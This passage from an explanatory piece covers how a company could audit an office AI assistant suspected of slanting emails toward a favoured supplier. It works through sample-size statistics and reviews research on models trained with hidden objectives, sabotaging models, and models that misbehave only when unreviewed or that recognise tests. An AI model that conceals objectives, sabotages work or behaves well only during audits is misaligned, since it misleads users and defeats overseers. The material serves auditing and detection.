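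The company should randomise whole decisions instead of people. If three of the seven lost access, they would still read emails that the assistant had edited for the other four, and the comparison would understate its effect. People also have to comply with the restriction. Reviewers at the machine learning conference ICML often broke a ban on AI, and employees with a private chatbot could easily do the same.

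The company also has to decide in advance what to count. The choice between A and B happens only once, so the company would need to count an outcome that recurs, such as whether a team stays with its existing supplier. A general measure of how well meetings went wouldn't be enough. Parisi and colleagues found steering only in where the money went, not in their measures of agreement or preference.

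### How many messages or decisions an audit needs

An audit that is too small will probably find nothing even if the assistant is biased. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of a given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift. For before-and-after pairs, the required number is approximately

*pairs = (2.80 × standard deviation ÷ shift)²*

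The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% significance level, and 0.84, which gives 80% power. Parisi and colleagues used a formula of the same form to plan their experiment. The inputs in the table are assumptions, not measurements from any company. The larger shift is the bias that was enough to change the vote in the mathematical model. The standard deviation describes how much the change varies from one email to the next.

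| Assumed shift in stance score | Assumed standard deviation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.15 | 144 |
| 0.035 | 0.30 | 576 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 1,764 |

The formula is valid only if the pairs are independent, and pairs from 144 emails by the same seven people are not. If each person contributes about 21 emails, and changes to two emails by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 20 × 0.1, or 3, to about 430. Collecting emails from more people is better than collecting more from each person.

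A yes-or-no outcome needs far more data. Suppose teams approve an existing supplier in 50% of decisions without the assistant and in 55% with it. The number of decisions needed in each group is about

*7.84 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.05² = 1,560*

The 7.84 is 2.80 squared. With two groups, the company would need 3,120 comparable decisions. At 200 a year, the trial would last nearly 16 years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

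A message audit can detect a slant that an outcome audit in one company almost certainly can't, because each edited email can be compared with its own draft, while a decision also depends on prices, personalities and everything else that differs between cases. But a shift in the emails doesn't prove that any decision changed. To test for that, a vendor with thousands of customers could run a larger trial, and a company whose teams divide budgets could measure the percentage given to each option, which usually contains more information than a yes or no.

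The choice of emails matters as much as their number. Suppose 1% of emails concern the two suppliers, and the assistant shifts only those emails, by 0.035. The average shift across all emails is then 0.00035. With the same standard deviation, an audit would need about 1.4 million pairs to detect the shift if it chose emails at random, but 144 if it selected emails about the suppliers.

Even an audit of the right size can't prove that an assistant is neutral. If the measured average shift across 144 independent pairs were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.025 to 0.025. The company should report that range instead of declaring the assistant unbiased.

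### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor can select the right emails only if someone already suspects a slant about suppliers. AI developers have studied the harder problem of finding an unknown objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded.

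AI agents did worse at the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Being able to inspect the model's internal activity and search its training data was key to the agents' success, but an office customer normally can't do either.

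Results were better when the auditor knew what to look for. Another of Anthropic's agents received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The seven colleagues are closer to this position, because they can ask directly whether the assistant favours A. But most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, and a slight preference for one supplier could be both subtle and rare.

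Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of a Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to disclose it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

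The agent reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as including self-promotion in summaries. It had more difficulty with narrow behaviours, such as scepticism of AI regulation that some models showed only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. An assistant that favoured A only in emails about contract renewals might similarly pass an audit that never mentioned renewals.

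Averages can hide such cases too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent first tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours by reading the conversations that the agent had rated most concerning. A company should therefore have someone read the emails that changed most, even if the average change is close to zero.

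### Assistants that behave differently during a test

The sabotaging models in that study were not trained to hide what they were doing, yet the written reasoning of one included speculation about whether a situation was real or a test. Treutlein and colleagues did not study models that recognise tests and behave well during them. Such an assistant could pass any audit that used artificial requests.

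In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for a related problem. They trained five models to misbehave, such as by not mentioning obvious risks, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. They trained five other models to behave well, for comparison. Ten kinds of trick prompt drew out the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups, so the researchers could not tell the groups apart by prompting alone.

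The researchers then briefly trained every model on blatant examples of the behaviour, letting only a small share of its adjustable parameters change. When 5% of the parameters could change, the models that already had the hidden behaviour adopted it faster than their counterparts without it. The method also worked on seven of the AuditBench models, even though the examples were related to their hidden behaviours rather than direct examples of them.

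To use this method, an auditor needs permission to train the model, a suspicion about what it does, and a comparison, such as a similar model without the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method could also miss an instruction in the system prompt, the most likely form of deliberate steering in an office, because that instruction isn't stored in the model's parameters.

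Logging real emails avoids much of the problem. If the software records every draft and its edited version, and the auditor samples them afterwards, the assistant has no separate test to recognise. This is a strong reason to keep some kind of log despite the risk to privacy, and saving only the scores would preserve most of the benefit.

### Biased judges and the lack of a neutral baseline

A language model that scores the emails for an audit may share the assistant's bias. It has probably learned from much the same text, and may also treat A as the safe choice. If it scores every email 0.05 too favourably to A, the error cancels out when the draft is compared with the edited version. But if it scores polished prose as more favourable to A, the error won't cancel, because the assistant has polished only the edited version. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave their AI judge five examples of each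 category to reduce such errors. A company could also have people score some of the pairs without knowing which version came first, and compare their scores with the AI judge's.

Deciding what a neutral assistant would do is harder. Röttger and colleagues treat the writer's draft as neutral, which makes sense if the aim is to preserve what people meant. But if the writer says that supplier A missed ten deliveries and the assistant corrects this to three, the stance score will move towards A for a good reason. Giving both suppliers equal space in a summary of forty emails would seem unfair if 35 of the emails raise the same well-founded complaint.

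The company and its staff have to decide what they want from the assistant, ideally before they see any results, because auditors can't settle that with better statistics. They might agree that the assistant can correct facts but must never make a writer sound more certain. An auditor could then test whether it follows that rule without defining neutrality in general.

### When the operator is the suspect

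The IT department in the supplier example writes the system prompt, runs the assistant and controls the log. If it planted the line about A's contract, it could remove the line before an audit and restore it afterwards. One safeguard is to save a fingerprint of the system prompt with every email, a short code that changes whenever the prompt's text changes. If the software sends these codes to someone outside the department, such as the staff's elected representatives, an auditor can later check that the prompt being tested was the one in use.

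That person also needs to be independent of the vendor. Google says that independent auditors have certified its AI products against standards for security, privacy and AI management, but such certification doesn't test whether a particular company's assistant favours A. An outside auditor who does test this will need access to confidential emails, and the company will have to agree not to suppress an unwelcome result.

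The seven colleagues can run one audit without permission to see the system prompt or the log. If company rules allow it, they can make the swapped requests from their own accounts, where the operator's instructions apply as usual. If the results vary as much as the earlier example assumed, they would need 144 pairs, or about 41 requests per person, spread over a few weeks so that they look like ordinary work. They would need to include the manager's account, because her emails may have the most influence.
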